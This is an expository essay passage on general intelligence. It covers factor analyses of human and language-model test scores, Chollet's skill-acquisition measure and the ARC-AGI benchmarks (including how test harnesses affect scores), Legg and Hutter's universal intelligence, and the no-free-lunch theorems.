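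Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by saying that abilities start out unrelated but help each other develop. Reading helps a child learn history, for example, and history gives the child more to read about. Suppose a person has three abilities, and each ends up at the level it would reach on its own plus a fifth of the final level of each of the other two. If each would reach 10 on its own, all three reach 16.7. If the first would instead reach 16 on its own, it ends up at 23.3 and the other two rise to 18.3. When the levels that the abilities would reach on their own vary independently from person to person, the final levels correlate at exactly 0.5, and the first factor again explains 67 per cent of the variance.

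Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. Tests draw on many processes, but some, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, are used in far more tests than others. A weakness in one of these limits a person's performance on many different problems, even if the person is good at the more specialised processes each problem requires. The tests correlate because they share these limiting processes, and g summarises the correlations.

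Analyzing the 0.5 table cannot show which of these explanations is right, but they predict different effects of a change. Strengthening a single common capacity would raise all three scores. In Thomson's example, strengthening B would raise two scores and leave the third unchanged. Under mutualism, raising the limit on one ability would also raise the others, but only gradually, as they grew.

### Language models as test subjects

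Factor analysis needs many test-takers who differ from one another, and these can be language models instead of people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took scores from a public leaderboard of models. For the 2024 journal version, they removed near-copies, leaving 591 of 3,862 models, and used 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance.

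They had also expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, in line with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but that model gave impossible results. They settled on a model with a general factor and a single extra factor for knowledge and reading combined.

The tests themselves partly explain the high correlations. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores far more reliable than those of a person who gets tired, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the tests involved spatial problems. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they measured nearly the same thing. Ilić and Gignac therefore used the term "artificial general ability" instead of AGI, and left open whether the models had intelligence or only acquired knowledge and skill, which they call achievement.

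Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, later applied a related method to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks and found an even stronger factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. They see this as a weakness of the benchmarks, most of which seem to measure the same thing. They also gave ten models Raven's matrices, a classic psychological test of human reasoning in which one works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result suggests that the general factor in language models may not extend far beyond the usual text benchmarks.

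Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though fewer than half of the possible scores were available. He had results for 22 of the models on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. He then analysed four periods separately.

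| Period | Models | Average correlation | First factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that from 2023 to early 2024 all the laboratories used the same method, larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. The laboratories then began to specialise. The last period covers reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

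The last figure is weak evidence. Four models with random scores on four benchmarks would give a first factor of about 60 per cent on average, because with so few models some benchmarks correlate by chance. Krakauer says he cannot confirm a second factor in that period. The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is based on groups of eight and seven models, and it may have causes other than specialisation. As he notes, benchmarks saturate. Once the leading models all score close to full marks on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with the noise on other tests. When he pooled the models and added them in order of release, the first factor never fell below 90 per cent.

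Krakauer also looked for specialisation underneath the general factor by subtracting the first factor from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He reads this as a sign of trade-offs, in which gains in one ability come with losses in another. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. That alone makes the average about −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average, because competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and programming, which suggests two clusters of related abilities.

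### Why models' scores rise together

Factor analysis describes differences between systems and can't show how any one of them works. Suppose a hundred cities each buy a switchboard, and rich cities pay for four good specialists while poor cities pay for four bad ones. Scores on ambulance routes will then correlate with scores on contracts, deliveries and exams. If each pair correlates at 0.87, the first factor, which is the city's budget, explains 90 per cent of the variance, although the specialists in each switchboard are unconnected. If every city instead buys an identical copy of the city model, the copies all get the same scores, so there is no variance for a factor to explain, even though each copy reasons from a single connected picture.

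Spending on language models has grown quickly, and later models tend to be better at everything because their developers had more computing power, more data and better methods. To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated the expected score on each benchmark for a model's release date, and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. Release dates accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in individual benchmark scores. After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the variance across five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent, but all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains some of the factor's strength, but far from all of it. The adjustment doesn't remove differences in spending between models released in the same month, which can be large.

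Model size, another part of the budget, correlated with the general factor at 0.54 among the models that Ilić and Gignac studied, measured by number of weights. Most of the gain came below about ten billion weights. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is mostly a proxy for size. He built a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fitted the data better by measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

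Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, kept a general factor in their analysis of over 4,000 leaderboard entries on six benchmarks. The factor rose steadily with model size, even after they controlled for who had submitted a model and how it was fine-tuned. The two findings can be reconciled, since a factor can be a stable feature of the scores and still consist largely of differences in size. Neither finding shows what the extra weights do. A larger network might have a better version of one mechanism that serves every subject, or it might have room for more separate mechanisms.

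Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a larger or cleaner collection contains more law, medicine and mathematics. A model could learn each subject separately from such a collection and still improve at all of them together. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. A laboratory with the resources to prepare its model for one well-known benchmark will probably prepare it for the rest, so the model's scores will rise together.

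Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries amount to far fewer than 4,000 independent test-takers. If one base model is strong in every subject, its hundreds of descendants will be too, and each will seem to confirm the correlation. Hardy and colleagues also found signs of shared behaviour unrelated to the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure, and these signs remained under every arrangement of factors they tried.

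The correlations rule out the idea that developers can only make a model better at law by making it worse at mathematics. If that were true, we would expect strong models in one subject to be weak in the other, and across the field as a whole they aren't. The factor also helps predict results, since a model that does well on several standard benchmarks will probably do well on another of the same kind. But all the rival explanations are compatible with these findings, as is the example of switchboards in a hundred cities.

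Changing one model and retesting it would give better evidence. If extra training in mathematics alone also raised its scores in law, reading and programming, money spent on those subjects could not be the reason. The cause could still be a single capacity, abilities that help each other, or a set of processes that happen to be used in all four subjects. If only programming improved, the result would look more like Thomson's overlapping processes, with mathematics and programming sharing some of them.

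## Generality as skill at learning unfamiliar tasks

A developer can improve a model's mathematics by training it on more mathematics, and with enough money can do the same for law, reading and programming. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, argued that high scores are poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill at any particular task by adding training data or building in their own knowledge. If the switchboard's owners commission a fifth specialist for flood defences, the switchboard gains a skill, but the owners' programmers did the learning. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

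### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, a system's intelligence is

$$I = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \left( V \times \frac{G}{P + E} \right)$$

The scope is the set of tasks the evaluator cares about. Chollet recommends limiting it to the kinds of task people can learn, because no learner can beat the others across every conceivable task (the no-free-lunch theorem, which section 5 explains). $V$ is the value of reaching a required level of skill at a task.

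The other three terms are fractions or multiples of the information in the task's solution. $P$, for priors, is the share of that information the system has before it starts learning. $E$, for experience, is the relevant information it receives while learning. At each step, $E$ counts all the relevant information in the data that the system does not yet have, so a fact the system fails to learn is counted again if it reappears. $G$, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing from the combination of the best possible solution to the training examples and everything built into the system. If the test only repeats the training examples, $G$ is zero.

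Suppose two systems learn to route ambulances in an unfamiliar city, and both stop when they get 90% of routes right. Each starts with a fifth of the information it needs, so $P$ is 0.2. Let $G$ be 0.5 and $V$ be 1, and let each lesson contain, on average, 0.08 of the solution that the learner doesn't yet have. The fast learner needs ten lessons, so its $E$ is 0.8 and its score is 0.5 divided by 1.0, or 0.5. The slow learner needs a hundred lessons, so its $E$ is 8 and its score is 0.5 divided by 8.2, or about 0.06. An examiner who tested only their routes would rate them equally. A third system, whose builders typed in all the routes, would also pass, but it would score zero because its $G$ is zero.

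Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces the solution, and no general procedure can find that length. The definition is also open to doubt. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word. A hospital with an emergency would prefer a slow learner who had finished medical school to a fast one who was about to start. The fast learner's advantage appears when the situation changes, as it did when the engineers opened the footway.

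### Grid puzzles

Chollet published the definition with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), which doesn't use the formula. The test is meant to keep priors and experience small for everyone, so that differences in score come mainly from learning. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it.

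Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output, both up to 30 by 30 cells. In one invented puzzle, the inputs contain blue outlines on a black background. In the outputs, yellow fills every closed outline, while outlines with a gap are unchanged. The test input has outlines of new shapes, one of them open at a corner, and the solver must produce the whole output grid without being told that gaps matter. If all the closed outlines in the examples happen to be squares, the rule "fill the squares" would fit the examples but produce the wrong output for the test.

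ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. In a harder version of the invented puzzle, the colour of the filling might depend on how many dots lie beside the outline, with a key at the edge of the grid matching numbers to colours. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded, runs the tests and an annual contest. It tried the version 2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve them. People took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for version 1, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

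Progress on version 1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without working through the problem did badly for years, and scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering. On version 2, ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent. By March 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, described both versions as effectively saturated.

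Some of that skill probably came from training on similar puzzles. While checking Gemini 3, the foundation found that the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the hidden puzzles were no longer very unfamiliar. A model trained this way can score well on a puzzle it has never seen without learning much from the puzzle's examples.

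Other systems have scored lower with far less experience. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde, describes a small network that started from random weights and learned from about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. CompressARC, a network that won an award from ARC Prize in 2025, had no pre-training and solved between 20 and 34 per cent of version 1. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that relies on priors. It has no neural network, only a search guided by built-in core knowledge, and it scored 13 per cent on the public puzzles of version 2. Under Chollet's formula, some of these systems might well rank above a large language model with twice the score, if the denominators could be calculated.

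### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released version 3, which replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

A game might open on a maze of grey walls with an orange block in it, a white frame in one corner and a green bar along the bottom. Pressing the first key moves the block up one cell and shortens the bar, which suggests that the player controls the block and the bar counts the remaining moves. The player steers the block into the frame, and nothing happens. On another try, the block crosses a purple cell and rotates 90 degrees. The notch in the block now lines up with the notch in the frame, and the level ends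 when the block enters the frame. The next level might have two purple cells and a wall that shifts each time the block rotates. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

To succeed, a player must explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The score depends on how many actions this takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the machine needs $a$, it scores

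$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

apart from a small bonus for beating the baseline. When the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error nearly worthless. Later levels count for more, and a level the machine never finishes scores zero. Calculation between moves is free, however long it takes.

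To set the baselines, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play the games in a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, all seeing it for the first time. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

The foundation's statement that people can solve all the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game. A typical person does not score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent. That average includes testers who gave up on a level, whom the baseline leaves out. A machine that scores 60 per cent may be a better player than most of the testers.

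### From under one per cent to a hundred

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that two newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent. These scores are from hidden games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation made those easier.

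In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. OpenAI's engineers thought this strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so they examined the test's harness and found that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

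OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and the other, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3 per cent, and its text output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. On hidden games, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. With the standard harness, setting Astra to reason longer made the test cheaper because it needed fewer moves to finish. The run that scored 38.6 per cent cost $48,090, and the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098.

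The ARC Prize Foundation announced the year's results on 4 December. Three newer models had taken the test by then, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
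| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The same announcement gave the results of the contest, in which entries must run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the version 2 track with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24 per cent, and three other teams also passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. The research group Tufa Labs won the version 3 track with 72.56 per cent, but that track's grand prize went unclaimed. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for version 2, close to the best commercial model's result a year earlier.

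### The models Astra wrote for itself

The foundation's staff noticed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into what they call compact symbolic world models. It wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. For the maze above, such notes might record the block's row, column and direction, and list rules: key 1 subtracts one from the row unless there is a wall; purple adds a quarter turn; the level ends if the block is in the frame and faces north. A player can use a few lines like these to work out the result of twenty moves without making any of them, which saves actions.

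Other researchers had already built this procedure into a harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against the record of past moves, and use it to plan. The model revises the program if a prediction fails. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which the model attaches a prediction to every batch of actions, so that the actions also test the prediction. Sol scored 85.1 per cent on the public games with this arrangement.

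Astra's notes are some evidence that it reasons from a model of the game rather than just reacting to each frame. Habits such as "when stuck, try the purple cell" would not let it beat the median tester on nearly every level. But the notes describe a single small, closed world with a few rules invented for the test. In the city model, the rules for streets, exams and loans would have to constrain one another, and a player can be excellent at modeling one game at a time without connecting any of those models.

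### Whether the harness is part of the system

Astra's scores in the two September tests differed by 37 points, although its weights were the same. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the harness that preserves its state, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. At the "none" setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably comes from keeping a better record of the game. Constantin also points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

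The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games, and the Duke researchers deserve the credit for that strategy.

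OpenAI's objection concerned a different kind of software, two settings that it uses in its products and that contain no information about games. People in the test centre could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Chollet largely conceded the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

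His formula supports this division. A harness with strategies for grid games adds to a system's priors and leaves less for it to work out, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. A general memory adds almost nothing to $P$ for any particular game. It does make the system better at learning, as a good memory does for a person. The 99.9 per cent figure is the relevant one for judging what Astra can learn when people use it with its usual software. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, though it favours models that write good notes.

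Near-perfect scores on the public games deserve less weight. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from about 30 per cent to 100 per cent inside the company's agent system, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The company had built the system to optimise code, which counts in favour of its generality. But anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, and the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model to rerun the games on which they had scored below 80, and kept the better result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists such runs separately from contest entries, which have nine hours to play games their builders have never seen, with one graphics card and no internet connection.

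Hand-built strategies may be becoming less useful. Tufa Labs, which led the contest at mid-year with a deliberately simple harness, told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had lowered its score and that most of its gains came from better models.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Version 3 tests only a narrow range of those skills. Its games are small and fully visible, respond at once to every move, and take a person a few minutes each. By design, they involve no language or knowledge of the world. Someone learning to nurse or run a bakery must cope with other people, consequences that arrive months later, and conflicting information. A machine that learns these games less efficiently than people do therefore falls short of the foundation's definition, but one that learns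 them as efficiently may still fall short on other skills. When Astra came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score, the test's makers said they were not claiming AGI.

The score also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it counts actions inside the game but not the enormous amount of training beforehand. The foundation tried to make that training irrelevant by inventing games unlike existing ones and unlike each other. It had taken similar care with the hidden puzzles of versions 1 and 2, and it now thinks that mass-produced imitations undermined them. If developers have also trained their systems on imitation games, part of the rise since March comes from that practice rather than from a better ability to learn, and we can't tell from the published scores how large that part is.

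The foundation calls its target the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and expects to keep replacing the test as machines catch up. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, aimed at what it calls the invention gap. Each version so far has contained only tasks that ordinary people could do on first sight, so the series would end when nobody could find any more such tasks that machines failed. This answers the fair complaint that a goal that moves after every success can never be reached. The answer will apply to version 4 only if ordinary people can pass it, which is uncertain because many people go years without inventing anything.

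### Keeping what was learned

Continual learning means keeping what one learns in one task and using it in the next. Chollet's formula leaves it out because it treats each task separately, and version 3 tests it only within a game, where later levels build on earlier ones. In the standard harness, a model's notes last until the game ends. The human testers played about nine games in a session, so they could apply lessons from one game to the next, such as that a shrinking bar is usually a bad sign.

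Most 2026 systems learn during a task by writing things down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The entry tries short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The model can still use these files after its input fills up and it has to start afresh. The test games never change the model's weights. Astra and the other commercial models also play with fixed weights, and depend on notes, summaries or preserved reasoning.

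Text files are a real form of memory that can last as long as anyone keeps them, and they would fix some of the amnesia for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. But they hold only what the model wrote down, and the model must find and reread the right page each time. A person who has played forty games gets quicker in ways they could not write down.

Changing the weights would come closer to that. Some contest entries do this for the grid puzzles by training briefly on the examples in the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, describes the third-placed entry as a pipeline of this kind. Vakde's network trains on all the puzzles together, so what it learns from one can help with another. But it learns them all at once, from a fixed collection. Learning them one after another is harder because training a network on new material tends to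 make it worse at what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

An examiner could measure continual learning by giving one copy of a system twenty related games in a row, giving a fresh copy only the twentieth, and comparing how many actions each needs on that game. Version 3 is badly suited to this because its designers rejected games that shared too much with one another. That rule keeps developers from preparing for the test and also removes most of what a player could carry over from one game to the next. Astra's 99.9 per cent therefore shows that it can learn a new game about as efficiently as a capable person, but not whether it would do any better on its hundredth game than on its first.

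## Whether any intelligence can be fully general

Chollet limits his measure to tasks that people can learn. Twelve years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007) had tried to define intelligence without that limit. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and took from them the idea that intelligence is the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made the range as wide as they could by including every environment that a computer could simulate.

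### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and $V$ is the agent's expected total reward there, from 0 to 1. Goals are specified only by the rewards, so a maze that rewards finding the exit is a different environment from the same maze with a reward for staying inside. $E$ contains every environment that a program can simulate, including those with chance events, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.

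$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones in order to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but the next number it gives is 58. (*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to the razor.)

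Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.125. An agent that earns 0.7 in both scores 0.7 × (0.125 + 0.031), or 0.109. So a specialist can score higher on this measure than a generalist, which would have to earn 0.8 in both environments to match it.

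A specialist in simple tasks does well on Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure gives more weight to tasks that short programs can describe. Deep Blue scores very low because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so perfect play adds almost nothing to the sum. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that just keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. A city with a bridge, a school and a bank would take an enormous program to describe, so skill at running one would also add very little to the score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is set up for the human senses.

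### The highest-scoring agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a weight of $2^{-K}$. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and less to the rest. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the hypotheses by weight, and takes the first step of the best one.

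AIXI resembles the city model taken to its limit, because each hypothesis is a complete program for everything the agent will observe. Nobody can build it, because finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter programs to check what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine which. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general nobody can know when it has found the shortest. Agents' scores are therefore incomputable too. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating them by testing agents in randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

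Even if AIXI could be built, it would be a poor choice for many jobs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. It would have to learn about roads by driving, while Google's cars start with a good deal of knowledge about them.

A high score also doesn't require reasoning from hypotheses about the world. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and less. They proved that an agent can score as close to AIXI as one likes by following a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period and then repeating any fixed action. Such an agent is a counterpart to Block's conversation machine. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result because they don't care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent.

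### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it. On a different reference machine, the two environments in the example might have complexities of 5 and 3 instead of 3 and 5. The specialist's score would then fall from 0.125 to 0.031, while the generalist's would stay at 0.109. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change this way. But any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines adds at most that length to $K$. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor, as long as the reference machine was simple.

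Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be drastic. They constructed machines on which a very short program describes a trap. The trap behaves like an ordinary environment as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses such a machine assigns the trap a high prior probability. Following the routine never produces evidence against the trap, so AIXI keeps to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it. If the routine predicts coin-like digits and gets only a third of them right, AIXI also gets only a third right, which is worse than random guessing.

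An AIXI built on one of these machines can score close to the minimum when the weights come from a different machine. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence by this measure is "entirely subjective". They regard their machines as unnatural. Capable agents might rank in much the same order on all natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

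The problem is less serious for prediction alone. A forecaster sees the data whatever it predicts, so a bad starting point causes only a limited number of errors, whereas an agent can avoid the evidence that would correct it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, abandon an absolute notion of simplicity. Their ideal predictor favours programs that are short given a particular store of information, such as the contents of a hard disk and the web. They prove that a rival can predict substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. This is a strong kind of generality, but it depends on the information the predictor starts with and requires unlimited computing.

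### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 that people often cite as proof that no system can be general. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions. Take a finite set of inputs, a finite set of values, and every function $f$ that assigns a value to each input. A search algorithm tries the inputs one at a time, without repeating any, and learns the value of each. As Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it, for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$, any number of steps $m$ up to the number of inputs, any performance measure $c$ and any score $s$,

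$$\sum_{f} \delta\big(s,\, c(y(f,m,a))\big) = \sum_{f} \delta\big(s,\, c(y(f,m,b))\big)$$

Here $y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that algorithm $a$ finds in $m$ steps, and $\delta$ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side counts the functions on which one algorithm gets the score $s$. The two counts are equal for every score, so the algorithms have the same average score over all functions.

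Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning. Suppose each of four streets is either clear or jammed, which allows sixteen patterns, and a learner has seen that the first three are clear. Two patterns fit what it has seen, one with the fourth street clear and one with it jammed, so predicting "clear" and predicting "jammed" are each right in one case out of two. With more streets, the patterns that fit still divide evenly between clear and jammed for each unseen street. If all patterns are equally likely, no learner does better than chance on the streets it hasn't seen.

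The theorem gives worlds without any pattern as much weight as worlds like ours, and there are vastly more patternless worlds. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version, in which all algorithms have the same average performance on a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling any function's values among its inputs always produces a function in the set. Sets that arise in practice rarely meet this condition. For example, a set might contain only functions in which travel times on neighbouring streets differ by at most ten minutes. Shuffling the times could put an hour-long street next to a five-minute one, producing a function outside the set. Some algorithms can then beat others on average.

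This doesn't tell us which algorithms they are. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems it meets, and that showing the world has patterns doesn't show that an algorithm matches them. Scientists usually choose between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training. Wolpert imagines a scientist who runs the same tests and picks the method that did worst. Averaged over all functions, this scientist does as well as the others. Past success can't establish which algorithms match either, as Ebtekar and colleagues show, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the theorem applies to it too. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some kinds of pattern more than others, that doesn't come entirely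 from data.

A single bias may still serve many subjects. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables looked nothing like pictures, the networks did well enough that the researchers could prove useful limits on their error rates for new data. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple number sequences even before training, when their weights are random. They explain these results by arguing that data from very different subjects are all far simpler than random data, and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity. People tend to collect data where they expect to find patterns, so these datasets may be easier to learn from than data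 from the world at large. But a general learner only has to handle problems that people want solved, and the theorem does not rule that out.

### Whether people are general

In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people play chess badly because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

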